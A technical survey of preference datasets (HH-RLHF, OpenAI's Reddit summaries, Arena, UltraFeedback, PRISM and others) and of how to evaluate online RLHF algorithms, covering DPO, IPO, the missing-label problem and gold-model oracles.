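# Preference datasets for evaluating online reinforcement learning from human feedback

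## Online RLHF and why a fixed dataset cannot test it alone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People choose which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and training makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. Developers usually apply RLHF after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate good example answers. Online RLHF trains the model on responses that it writes during training. Researchers who propose online algorithms often compare them on public preference datasets, which contain judgements of responses that other models wrote earlier. Most of the problems with these comparisons come from this mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model writes during training.

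### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from the PRISM dataset. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and its answer was preferred. The label records only that choice, without a score for either answer or any indication of whether the name or the advice was the reason for it.

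To get from choices to scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same preference probability, 0.73, as rewards of 101 and 100, so no number of comparisons can reveal the absolute level of a reward.

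A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. It is usually a language model whose last layer engineers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. Fitting it means minimising this loss over the preference pairs:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A model that gives the preferred response a score of 1 and the rejected response a score of 0 has a loss of 0.31 on that pair. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31.

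Next comes the policy: the language model, seen as a rule $\pi$ that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability. Training it to chase reward alone goes badly, because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of responses it learned from. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

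The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose only two responses are possible, the starting policy gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy produces the better response 73% of the time, for an average reward of 0.73 minus a KL penalty of 0.11. Producing it every time would raise the reward to 1 but the penalty to 0.69. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is so small that the best policy produces the better response more than 99.99% of the time.

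The best policy under this objective has a closed form: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran that formula backwards. If the reward fixes the best policy, then a policy also implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Putting the implied reward into the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model:

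$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The gap $h$ measures how much more strongly the policy favours $y_w$ over $y_l$ than the starting policy did. In the two-response case with $\beta = 1$, the starting policy has a gap of 0 and a loss of 0.69. A policy that gives $y_w$ a probability of 0.73 and $y_l$ a probability of 0.27 has a loss of 0.31, the same as the reward model that scored the pair 1 and 0.

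DPO has a weakness, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out. Say that 80% of people would prefer $y_w$. Three annotators will all choose it about half the time ($0.8^3 = 0.51$), and the data then look like certainty. On such data DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses, and its optimum gives $y_l$ a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL charge has stopped working. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), aims at a gap of fixed size:

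$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 1$ the target gap is 0.5. The policy at 0.73 and 0.27 has a gap of 1, so IPO moves it back towards 0.62 and 0.38.

### Two meanings of "online"

DPO and IPO were originally offline methods, which learn only from preference pairs collected before training. An experimenter can make either one online by replacing the recorded responses with on-policy responses, which are sampled from the current version of the model. The new responses must then be judged, and the literature uses "online" for two quite different ways of doing this.

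One form of online RLHF could be called online sampling. Experimenters fit a reward or preference model once to the existing labels, then use it to judge new responses for the rest of the run. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes online IPO, which uses this approach. The current policy generates both responses in a pair, a trained preference model picks the winner, and the experimenters update the policy using the ordinary IPO loss.

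Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same arrangement to isolate the effect of sampling. Their online and offline versions shared a loss and a set of prompts, and the judge used in online training had learned from the same pairs as the offline version. Online training still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence on four open datasets. The win rate is how often a separate "golden" preference model prefers the policy's responses to those of a fixed baseline. The gap was wider on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two datasets. Tuning is unlikely to explain it, because Tang and colleagues pooled many hyperparameter settings for the offline method and used only one for the online method.

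This result is slightly odd because no new human judgement entered the online runs. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) conjecture that a reward model generalises better to unfamiliar responses than a policy does, which would make its scores for newly generated responses useful.

The other arrangement is online labelling, in which new preference labels are collected during training on the policy's own responses. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the projects behind Claude and Llama 2 gave crowdworkers new models roughly every week and collected new comparisons. The Claude project's account, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), notes that it uses "online" unconventionally, because the team retrained a new model at each iteration instead of continuing to train the old one.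 Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained on static data, but the online models also had about 20% more data and better hyperparameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fresh labels.

Online RLHF methods differ in how many labels they collect between policy updates. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves the word "iterative" for methods that collect large batches between updates, a compromise experimenters have to make because of the cost of updating a language model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead update both the reward model and the policy as choices come in. Their algorithm used fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF that had used 200,000.

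Researchers disagree about what separates online from offline RLHF. Tang and colleagues treat online sampling as the canonical online RLHF. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classes much the same procedure as offline learning, because the policy interacts only with a reward model inside the learner and never with the people whose preferences matter. Readers who see the claim that "online beats offline" therefore need to check which methods were compared.

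The two arrangements also have different dataset requirements. Online sampling needs enough labelled pairs to fit a proxy reward model (the one the algorithm optimises), some prompts, and a gold model, which the experimenter treats as the truth when scoring the result. Querying the proxy uses no labels, so Tang and colleagues budget KL divergence instead. Online labelling needs prompts and an oracle, a source of preference labels that can label any two responses the policy might write. Recorded labels are optional. The important limit here is the label budget, the number of labels an algorithm may request.

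### Online labelling as a dueling bandit

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe online labelling as a contextual dueling bandit. A bandit problem is a repeated choice in which the learner gets feedback only on what it chose. "Dueling" means that the feedback is a comparison between two choices, and "contextual" means that each round opens with a new situation. For a language model, a round goes as follows:

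1. A prompt $x_t$ arrives.
2. The algorithm picks two responses, $y_t$ and $y_t'$.
3. The oracle returns one label, preferring $y_t$ with probability $P(y_t \succ y_t' \mid x_t)$.
4. The algorithm updates itself on everything it has gathered so far.

Exploration happens in step 2 and means choosing prompts or responses for labelling because their labels are likely to be informative. How heavily an experimenter should penalise exploration depends on who sees the responses. The regret of a round is the reward of the best possible response minus the average reward of the two that the algorithm picked. If the best response has reward 1 and the algorithm shows responses with rewards 1 and 0, the regret is 0.5. A company that learns from live users wants to keep total regret low, since each response goes to somebody who wanted a good answer. A bad response does no such harm when it goes to a paid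 annotator, so the experimenter can judge the algorithm by the quality of its final policy for a given number of labels. An algorithm that keeps showing annotators poor but informative pairs could have very high total regret and still produce an excellent final policy for the number of labels it used.

Rafailov and colleagues note that dueling bandits receive their labels online, while work on human preferences typically starts from a fixed batch of labels. Researchers use fixed batches because labeling is expensive. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online by nature but offline in practice, because asking a person about every response is usually infeasible.

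### The missing label

A preference dataset might contain a prompt asking for an explanation of why the sky is blue for a six-year-old, two responses, A and B, and a label marking A as preferred. If the policy being trained by an online algorithm then generates two new responses to the same prompt, C and D, the dataset has no label showing which of them is better.

A recorded label comparing responses A and B does not apply when the policy writes C and D. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label is evidence about $r(A) - r(B)$ and by itself does not constrain $r(C)$ or $r(D)$. It would help little even if the policy wrote A again alongside C. A reward model can score C and D, but only by extrapolating from what they have in common with labeled responses. Paying people to compare C with D would not provide a label for another algorithm, which will write E and F for the same prompt.

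Researchers on recommender systems met this problem much earlier. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, had logs from Yahoo's front page, which recorded whether a reader clicked on the displayed article but not whether they would have clicked on any other. Their method, called replay, runs the new algorithm through the log and keeps only the events in which it picks the article that the reader actually saw. If the logging system chose uniformly at random among $K$ articles, the resulting estimate of the new algorithm's performance is unbiased, but each usable event requires about $K$ logged events. With 20 articles, 1,000 usable events require about 20,000 logged events.

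Replay is impractical for free text because a policy will almost never reproduce both logged responses. Even if it gave each of the 100 tokens (word pieces) in response A a probability of 0.9, it would write A only about once in 38,000 attempts, and it would also have to write B. Matches become even less likely as training continues. Dong and colleagues cite a figure from the Claude project in which the trained policy's probability for a response, divided by the starting policy's, averaged more than $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

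The remaining option is a simulator, which Li and colleagues were trying to avoid. RLHF experimenters commonly use a gold model in place of people, as *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) does, though labels can come from other sources. The old complaint that simulators introduce modelling bias applies fully here.

An experiment can also avoid the problem by letting the algorithm query only recorded responses, so that every query has a recorded preference label. This tests how the algorithm chooses what to label, but not how a policy learns from responses it generates itself.

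A good deal of the dataset remains useful all the same:

- The prompts. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, take the prompts of a dataset called UltraFeedback and discard its labels, since every algorithm in their comparison writes its own responses.
- The responses. They are training data for the offline baseline. When the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues also fit a starting policy to the preferred ones.
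- The labels, as material for fitting an oracle. Dong and colleagues pool many open datasets for this purpose.
- Held-out pairs, to measure how often the oracle agrees with people on comparisons it never trained on. This checks the oracle on responses like A and B, when the experiment will ask it about C and D. Nor can accuracy on recorded pairs replace a test of what the policy writes: Tang and colleagues found little correlation between a policy's accuracy at classifying pairs and the quality of its responses.

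### What can change which algorithm wins

When an experimenter uses a dataset and an oracle to compare two algorithms, the label quality, prompt diversity or coverage of the data could reverse the result.

Label quality matters because algorithms respond differently to bad labels. The 80% preference that looked like certainty, for example, disables DPO's KL penalty but not IPO's. A ranking of the two on scarce, noisy labels may therefore not hold on plentiful ones. An oracle can also have too little noise. Singhal and colleagues use a deterministic reward model, which always gives the same answer for the same pair, and they acknowledge that this misses the randomness of human feedback. Their algorithm skips pairs that its own reward models rate as near toss-ups, with a preference probability between roughly 0.29 and 0.71. Removing this filter hurt performance only slightly in their tests.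 The filter might matter much more with human labelers, whose answers on such pairs vary, but a deterministic oracle can't test this.

How much an algorithm can gain from choosing which prompts to label depends on how diverse the prompts are. Singhal and colleagues train an ensemble of reward models, send the prompts on which its members disagree to the oracle, and use the ensemble to label the rest. When they replaced this rule with random selection at the same average rate, the mean win rate over three seeds fell at every label budget that the two versions shared. The gain depends on the ensemble's uncertainty varying between prompts. On a narrow set, such as summaries of posts from one forum, the uncertainty may be similar for every prompt, and a selective algorithm could then perform no better than one that labels prompts as they arrive. A set with many easy prompts would exaggerate the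 selective algorithm's advantage.

Coverage is how well the responses in a dataset represent those that a policy of interest would produce. An offline method depends on it directly: if nothing like C is in the data, the method has no evidence that C is good. The dependence can be subtler than that. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how the policy that IPO settles on varies with the way the compared responses were sampled, and the formula that Calandriello and colleagues give for that policy makes the reason plain. With $\mu$ for the source of the recorded responses, it is

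$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]\Big)$$

so IPO rewards a response for beating whatever happens to be in the dataset. Imagine that C beats weak responses 90% of the time and strong ones 30%, while D manages 60% and 50%. (The Bradley–Terry model rules such a pattern out; real preferences may not.) A dataset of weak responses then favours C, and a dataset of strong ones favours D.

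Tang and colleagues found that broader data coverage could not by itself convincingly explain why online methods outperform offline ones. The offline method did reliably improve when its data came from a source close to the starting policy. The size of an online algorithm's lead therefore probably depends in part on who wrote the dataset's responses, and a dataset written by models very different from the starting policy may put the offline baseline at a disadvantage.

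## Choosing a dataset: how the main ones were built

The prompts, responses and labels in a preference dataset can come from three unrelated sources. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by taking prompts from six older collections, collecting answers from 17 language models, and asking GPT-4 to score them. If an online experiment fits its oracle to these scores, GPT-4's preferences influence which algorithm performs best, which using only the prompts avoids.

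Two older datasets are unusually interesting for online work because people labelled responses from successive models while training continued. OpenAI built one from Reddit posts, and Anthropic built the other from conversations.

### OpenAI's Reddit summaries

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts. They started with about 3 million posts whose writers had added their own summary (a "TL;DR"). They kept only posts from forums a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. Without the length limit, a summary could win simply by being longer.

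The team hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling firms, paid them by the hour, and trained them on shared examples. Before seeing a post, a labeller read each summary on its own and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed summaries that make sense only to someone who has read the post. The labeller then compared the two summaries, using a 9-point scale to show how confident they were that one was better. The team told labellers to give most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post and least to the summary's style.

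The summaries came from the Reddit authors and whatever models the team had at the time, with no systematic plan. Even so, the paper's label counts show that the dataset grew over successive rounds of training. The team trained the first reward model on about 10,800 labels, all on summaries by Reddit authors or a supervised model, and later reward models on about 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700. In the final pool, about 14,700 comparisons (23%) include at least one summary by a policy that the team had trained with reinforcement learning against an earlier reward model. Stiennon and colleagues call their method offline because they alternated large batches of labelling with retraining, but it is close to online labelling with very few rounds.

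Each record in the release, documented in OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), includes the policy behind each summary, the batch, an anonymous code for the labeller and the confidence rating. Researchers can sort the labels by batch to see how the responses change. In most batches, the team also repeated a comparison between the supervised model's summaries and the Reddit authors' own. The labellers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant, so differences between early and late batches are unlikely to come from a change in the labellers.

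### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") is the dataset behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues. Most of its labellers were US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data. Early on, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data collected. The team read workers' conversations and chose which workers to keep based on variety and sophistication, assuming that people who write interesting prompts also judge responses well. It did not filter workers by how often their labels agreed with other people's, and their agreement with Anthropic's researchers later turned out to be poor.

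A worker opened a conversation by asking the model for help with any text-based task. The model gave two responses, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one before continuing the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The team told workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them judge helpfulness by intuition. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

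This procedure is awkward for online experiments because the "prompt" in most comparisons is a conversation that already includes replies from Anthropic's model. Suppose a worker asks for a packing list, picks one of two lists, and then asks for a shorter version. A policy that trains on the second request has to continue from a list in another model's style. An experimenter can avoid this by keeping only opening messages, but with four comparisons per conversation, that discards about three quarters of the data.

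The interface also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the chosen response, and the team dropped comparisons at the weakest level, so most near-ties are missing from HH-RLHF. An online algorithm often needs labels for near-ties, because two responses sampled from the same policy are often much alike. Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs therefore gives little indication of how well an oracle will label these pairs.

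For the harmlessness data, workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two. Helpfulness conversations therefore tend to get better as they go on, while harmlessness conversations get worse. Bai and colleagues came to regret this choice and advise others to collect the better response instead. Beyond the first turn, the data never show what a sophisticated response to a harmful request would look like, and some of the team's early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. An online experimenter can still use the harmful prompts, since the policy will generate its own responses to them.

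HH-RLHF's prompts also differ from those that people write on their own initiative. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to predict a conversation's source from the user's messages alone. Of seven datasets, HH-RLHF was the easiest to recognise.

### The base, rejection-sampling and online parts

Anthropic divided the comparisons by the kind of model that wrote the responses:

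- The base part has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The responses come from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt contained examples of a good assistant.
- The rejection-sampling part has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. The same model wrote several candidate responses, usually 16, and a preference model fitted to the base part selected among them.
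- The online part has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons. The responses come from a series of RLHF policies, which the team updated roughly weekly over about five weeks.

For each update, the team added the latest comparisons to the old ones, trained new preference models on the mixture, and used them to train new policies. RLHF narrows the range of responses a model gives, so the team deployed several snapshots at once to keep the comparisons varied.

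The helpfulness figures add up to 118,000, which matches the 118,263 that Cui and colleagues count. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) gives 161,000 training examples and 8,550 test examples for the whole release. The harmlessness comparisons come only from the base part, according to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026). Adding these 42,000 comparisons to the 118,000 for helpfulness gives 160,000, so the original figures seem to describe the training portion. Results reported "on HH-RLHF" may cover the whole release or only the helpfulness data.

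### What the online part can and cannot test

Experimenters can use HH-RLHF to test how accurate a reward model remains as the policy improves, with human labels instead of a gold model. They can fit a reward model to the base part and measure its accuracy on the online part. This test needs a control because the online pairs are harder. Even Anthropic's final preference model, which was trained on all three parts, had an accuracy of 67% on held-out online pairs, compared with 70% on rejection-sampling pairs and 74% on base pairs. The control would be a second reward model, fitted to the same number of comparisons drawn from all three parts and scored on the same online pairs.

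Researchers can also use it to test whether newer data are worth more than older data. Bai and colleagues ran a version of this test with equal amounts of data and identical settings. They trained one policy using 44,000 base comparisons and another using about 15,000 from each part, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. But the gain might come largely from rejection sampling, which supplied as many comparisons as the online policies did and involves no reinforcement learning. Someone could use the released data to run the missing test, training one policy using 22,000 base comparisons and another using 22,000 online ones. They would still need people or an oracle to judge the resulting policies.

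An algorithm that chooses which recorded pairs to label can also treat the three parts as a stream, with the base part arriving first. Within the online part, nobody can sort the comparisons by week or by policy, because each example consists only of a prompt and two responses, with one marked as preferred. OpenAI's summaries are better for this purpose.

The online part records a single run, so it cannot show how a different algorithm would have performed. This missing-label problem extends to the prompts, because workers were replying to what they saw and would have written different messages to a different policy. The online part also cannot show how much exploration helps. The team did not explore beyond deploying several snapshots, so we cannot tell from the 22,000 comparisons whether 5,000 well-chosen ones would have worked as well.

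The workers changed along with the models. Bai and colleagues suspect that the quality of their workers improved during the project. They also discouraged repetition, which may have pushed experienced workers towards more esoteric conversations, and weeks of talking to better models may have raised workers' expectations. Any of these changes could explain a difference between the base and online parts. Repeating a standard comparison, as OpenAI did, would have helped to separate their effects.

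### Votes from the public

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets its labels from people who want to try out models for free. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the platform shows responses from two anonymous models it has chosen. Using their own criteria, the visitor votes for one response, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then learns which models wrote the responses.

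People refer to at least three different releases as "the Arena data". The earliest, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), contains 33,000 conversations, which Arena says took place from April to June 2023 and involved 20 models and over 13,000 users. The largest is a log of 1.8 million votes up to August 2024, without prompts or responses. The most recent has the full text of 140,000 conversations from between 17 April and 25 July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). None of these is the whole record, since Arena shares only a portion of its votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had already reported more than 240,000 votes in *Chatbot Arena* by early 2024.

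The log without text cannot be used to train a reward model, but it is well suited to a simpler bandit problem, in which the algorithm chooses which two models to compare next and tries to find the best one. Replay fails for free text but is practical here because there are only 129 models and many pairs were compared repeatedly. The platform changed how often it sampled each model, so a replay experiment has to correct for that.

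In the 2025 release, the newer interface lets a visitor continue after a vote with two new models, both of which receive the winning response as part of the conversation. One session therefore contains 118 votes. About 70% of votes are the first in their session, so keeping one comparison per visit leaves roughly 98,000. The simplest policy for votes of "both are bad" is to drop them, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them. Chen and colleagues found that these votes also became more common over time, even for pairs of models that had not changed.

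The French government has run a similar site since October 2024. *compar:IA* (2026) reports more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by 7 February 2026, mostly from French speakers. Many of the prompts have no vote, but an online experiment that needs only prompts can still use them.

Researchers have also inferred preferences from votes that people cast for other reasons. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how this works in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a set of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. SHP treats a comment as preferred if it was posted later than the other comment in the pair and still got a higher score. The timing matters because older comments have had longer to collect votes. People wrote all of these comments, so they may look quite unlike anything a policy would write, and people can upvote a comment for being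 funny as easily as for being helpful.

### Datasets for narrower questions

PRISM records information about its participants as well as their preferences. The 1,500 participants came from 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. An experimenter could use the dataset to test whether an algorithm's advantage depends on whose preferences the oracle represents. The oracle would have to represent a group, because about five conversations per participant are too few to model one person.

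Community Alignment, from Meta, is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Its builders deliberately generated candidate responses that differed from one another, since samples from the same model tend to express similar values. Even with a dataset this large, a narrow research question can leave far fewer usable examples. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, kept only examples that passed a filter based on the claims users made, which left 10,964 from Community Alignment and 18,064 from HH-RLHF.

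NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets contain human judgements of responses to a wide range of requests. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs of responses with a rating for each response, and HelpSteer2-Preference adds direct choices between the responses in each pair. A researcher can therefore check whether a result depends on whether labellers rated responses or chose between them. HelpSteer3-Preference has more than 40,000 pairs and adds requests involving coding, science and languages other than English.

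PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a response can be preferred on one and rejected on the other. This makes it the natural choice for algorithms that must trade the two off. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* describes the labels as human. The 2024 version has about 167,000 preferences over responses from Llama-family models. Earlier versions differ, so a paper that uses the dataset should specify the version.

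### Labels from AI

UltraFeedback is a common choice for online experiments, and its labels come from GPT-4 rather than people. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and, for each one, picked four of 17 models at random to answer it. They gave GPT-4 the four responses together, and it scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models, so it scored its own responses on about a quarter of the prompts.

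Researchers have to derive preference pairs from these scores, and they do it in different ways. The four responses to each prompt make six pairs, or 383,802 across all the prompts. Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because equal scores give no preference. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common alternative that pairs the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one, which gives at most one pair per prompt. The training sets in two papers that use UltraFeedback could therefore differ in size by a factor of five.

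The 17 models range from Pythia-12B to GPT-4. Cui and colleagues chose them to be dissimilar, so many pairs contrast a strong response with a plainly weak one. An online algorithm compares two samples from one policy, which are much closer in quality. This is a good reason to keep only the prompts, as Singhal and colleagues did in *AERO*. The result then depends on GPT-4 only if the new oracle does, which is worth checking because some popular reward models were trained on UltraFeedback.

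Nectar also uses AI labels. Its builders ranked several responses to each prompt based on GPT-4's judgements. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human datasets, including HH-RLHF and OpenAI's summaries, with synthetic versions in which one small model writes the responses and a larger one, Qwen-3-32B, labels them. This kind of comparison shows what a budget can buy, but it cannot isolate the effect of the labeller because the responses also differ. Isolating that effect would require having an AI relabel the original pairs.

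### Robot control

Many online preference algorithms were first tested on simulated robots. In the robot datasets, a person watches two short clips of a robot moving and picks the better one, so the person compares trajectories (sequences of positions and actions) instead of responses. Human-labelled sets often hold only 100 to 500 pairs. Even with all 100 pairs of a small set used for testing, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is too large to separate two decent reward models.

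The missing label is much less of a problem here because the simulator usually has a built-in reward that can score any new trajectory. An algorithm can therefore get as many labels as it needs. The human pairs are mainly useful for checking whether people agree with the built-in reward.

### The largest open human datasets

Which dataset is the largest depends on what counts as a human label. The Arena log has the largest number of direct votes, 1.8 million, but no text. A later version of SHP has 4.8 million responses, with preferences inferred from votes on Reddit and similar sites. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset for long answers to questions, draws on that version of SHP and two older collections, so its size is a poor guide to how many new judgements people made.

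The largest dataset with full text and deliberate human choices appears to be compar:IA, which is also the largest of the 2026 releases. It collected 250,000 votes, but the downloadable files may contain fewer. Community Alignment and HH-RLHF come next in size. Lambert instead names the HelpSteer line as the largest recent human preference data released for models. This is hard to reconcile with the raw counts, and Lambert is probably referring to data that a developer collected to train its own models.

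| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels | Size | Most useful part for online work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Reddit posts | Reddit authors and OpenAI models | Trained, paid people | 64,832 pairs | Labels by batch, with policies named |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' conversations | Anthropic's 52B models | The same crowdworkers | 161,000 training and 8,550 test pairs | Human labels on successive models |
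| Arena, 2023 release | Site visitors | 20 models | The same visitors | 33,000 conversations | Prompts |
| Arena, 2025 release | Site visitors | 53 models | The same visitors | 140,000 conversations | Recent prompts and human votes |
| compar:IA | Mostly French-speaking visitors | Models on the site | The same visitors | Over 250,000 votes | Over 600,000 prompts |
| Community Alignment | Annotators' conversations | Language models | People in five countries | Almost 200,000 comparisons | Varied responses for fitting an oracle |
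| PRISM | 1,500 participants | 21 models | The same participants | 8,011 conversations | Labels tied to known groups |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Requests across many tasks and languages | Language models | People | Over 40,000 pairs | Human labels on coding and science |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety-related questions | Llama-family models | People | About 167,000 preferences | Two labels that can conflict |
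| SHP | Reddit posts | Reddit commenters | Inferred from Reddit votes | 385,000 pairs | Prompts |
| UltraFeedback | Six older collections | 17 models | GPT-4 | 63,967 prompts, 340,025 pairs | Prompts |

Licences differ, which matters to anyone who plans to republish a derived dataset. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the 2025 Arena release under CC BY 4.0, which permits reuse with credit, and NVIDIA uses the same licence for HelpSteer. The French site publishes under Etalab 2.0, a French government open licence, while PKU-SafeRLHF excludes commercial use. The Reddit posts that OpenAI's summaries are based on have a CC BY 4.0 licence, but OpenAI's repository has separate terms. For HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PRISM and Community Alignment, the applicable terms are in the download. An open licence on the labels may not settle whether the responses can be reused. Arena tells users of its 2023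 data to follow the terms of whichever model wrote the text, and UltraFeedback raises the same issue because it includes responses from GPT-4 and Bard.

### Which dataset suits which question

The standard question is whether one online algorithm trains a better policy than another on the same label budget. Varied prompts and a trustworthy oracle matter most for answering it. The 2025 Arena release is a better default than UltraFeedback because it has recent prompts and human votes to check the oracle against. UltraFeedback remains useful for comparison with earlier papers.

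Other questions call for different data:

- To study how a reward model ages as the policy moves, use OpenAI's summaries if the order of collection matters and HH-RLHF if the experiment needs conversations.
- To compare online with offline training, use a dataset whose responses resemble the starting policy's. OpenAI's summaries make this easiest, because an experimenter can fit a starting policy to the Reddit authors' summaries and see which model wrote each of the others.
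- To test a rule for choosing which pairs to label, without training a policy, use UltraFeedback. With scores for all four responses to each prompt, an algorithm can request any of the six pairs and get an answer, except where the scores tie. The labels are GPT-4's, so a second test on human-labelled pairs from HH-RLHF is worthwhile.
- To test whether an advantage survives a change in whose preferences count, use PRISM or Community Alignment. If the conflict is between helpfulness and safety, use PKU-SafeRLHF.
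- To find bugs cheaply, use short summaries or a simulated robot, where a full training run costs far less than it does with long conversations.

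## Supplying labels for responses the dataset does not contain

When a policy writes two responses that no dataset contains, the experimenter needs another source of labels. The table lists the six main ones.

| Source of labels | What it needs | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold model fitted to the dataset | Recorded pairs and a large pretrained model | One training run, then a score per response | Unreliable scores for responses unlike the recorded ones |
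| Reward model trained on other human data | A model to download | A score per response | Tastes that differ from the dataset's, such as a liking for length |
| Language-model judge | A strong model and written instructions | A verdict per comparison | Preferences for length, lists or whichever response comes first |
| Pool scored in advance | Prompts, many models and a judge | Every response and score, before the first run | No labels for the policy's own responses |
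| Replay of recorded labels | A log, with the chance that each pair had of entering it | Almost nothing | Too few usable rounds |
| Live human labelling | Annotators, instructions and an interface | Money and waiting time for every label | Too few labels to repeat the experiment |

### Fitting a gold model

Most gold-model experiments follow a design by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how hard one can optimise a reward model before the responses get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken a great many labels, so they used a model instead:

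1. Fit a gold model to human preferences. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 with RLHF.
2. Label pairs with it. The starting policy wrote pairs of responses, and the team marked whichever response had the higher gold score as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. Train a proxy reward model on those labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
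4. Optimise against the proxy. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
5. Score the chosen responses with the gold model.

Tang and colleagues adapted the design to public datasets. They fitted an 11-billion-parameter gold model to each dataset and then used it to relabel the recorded pairs. Without relabelling, an offline method would train on the human labels but be scored by a model that might disagree with a quarter of them.

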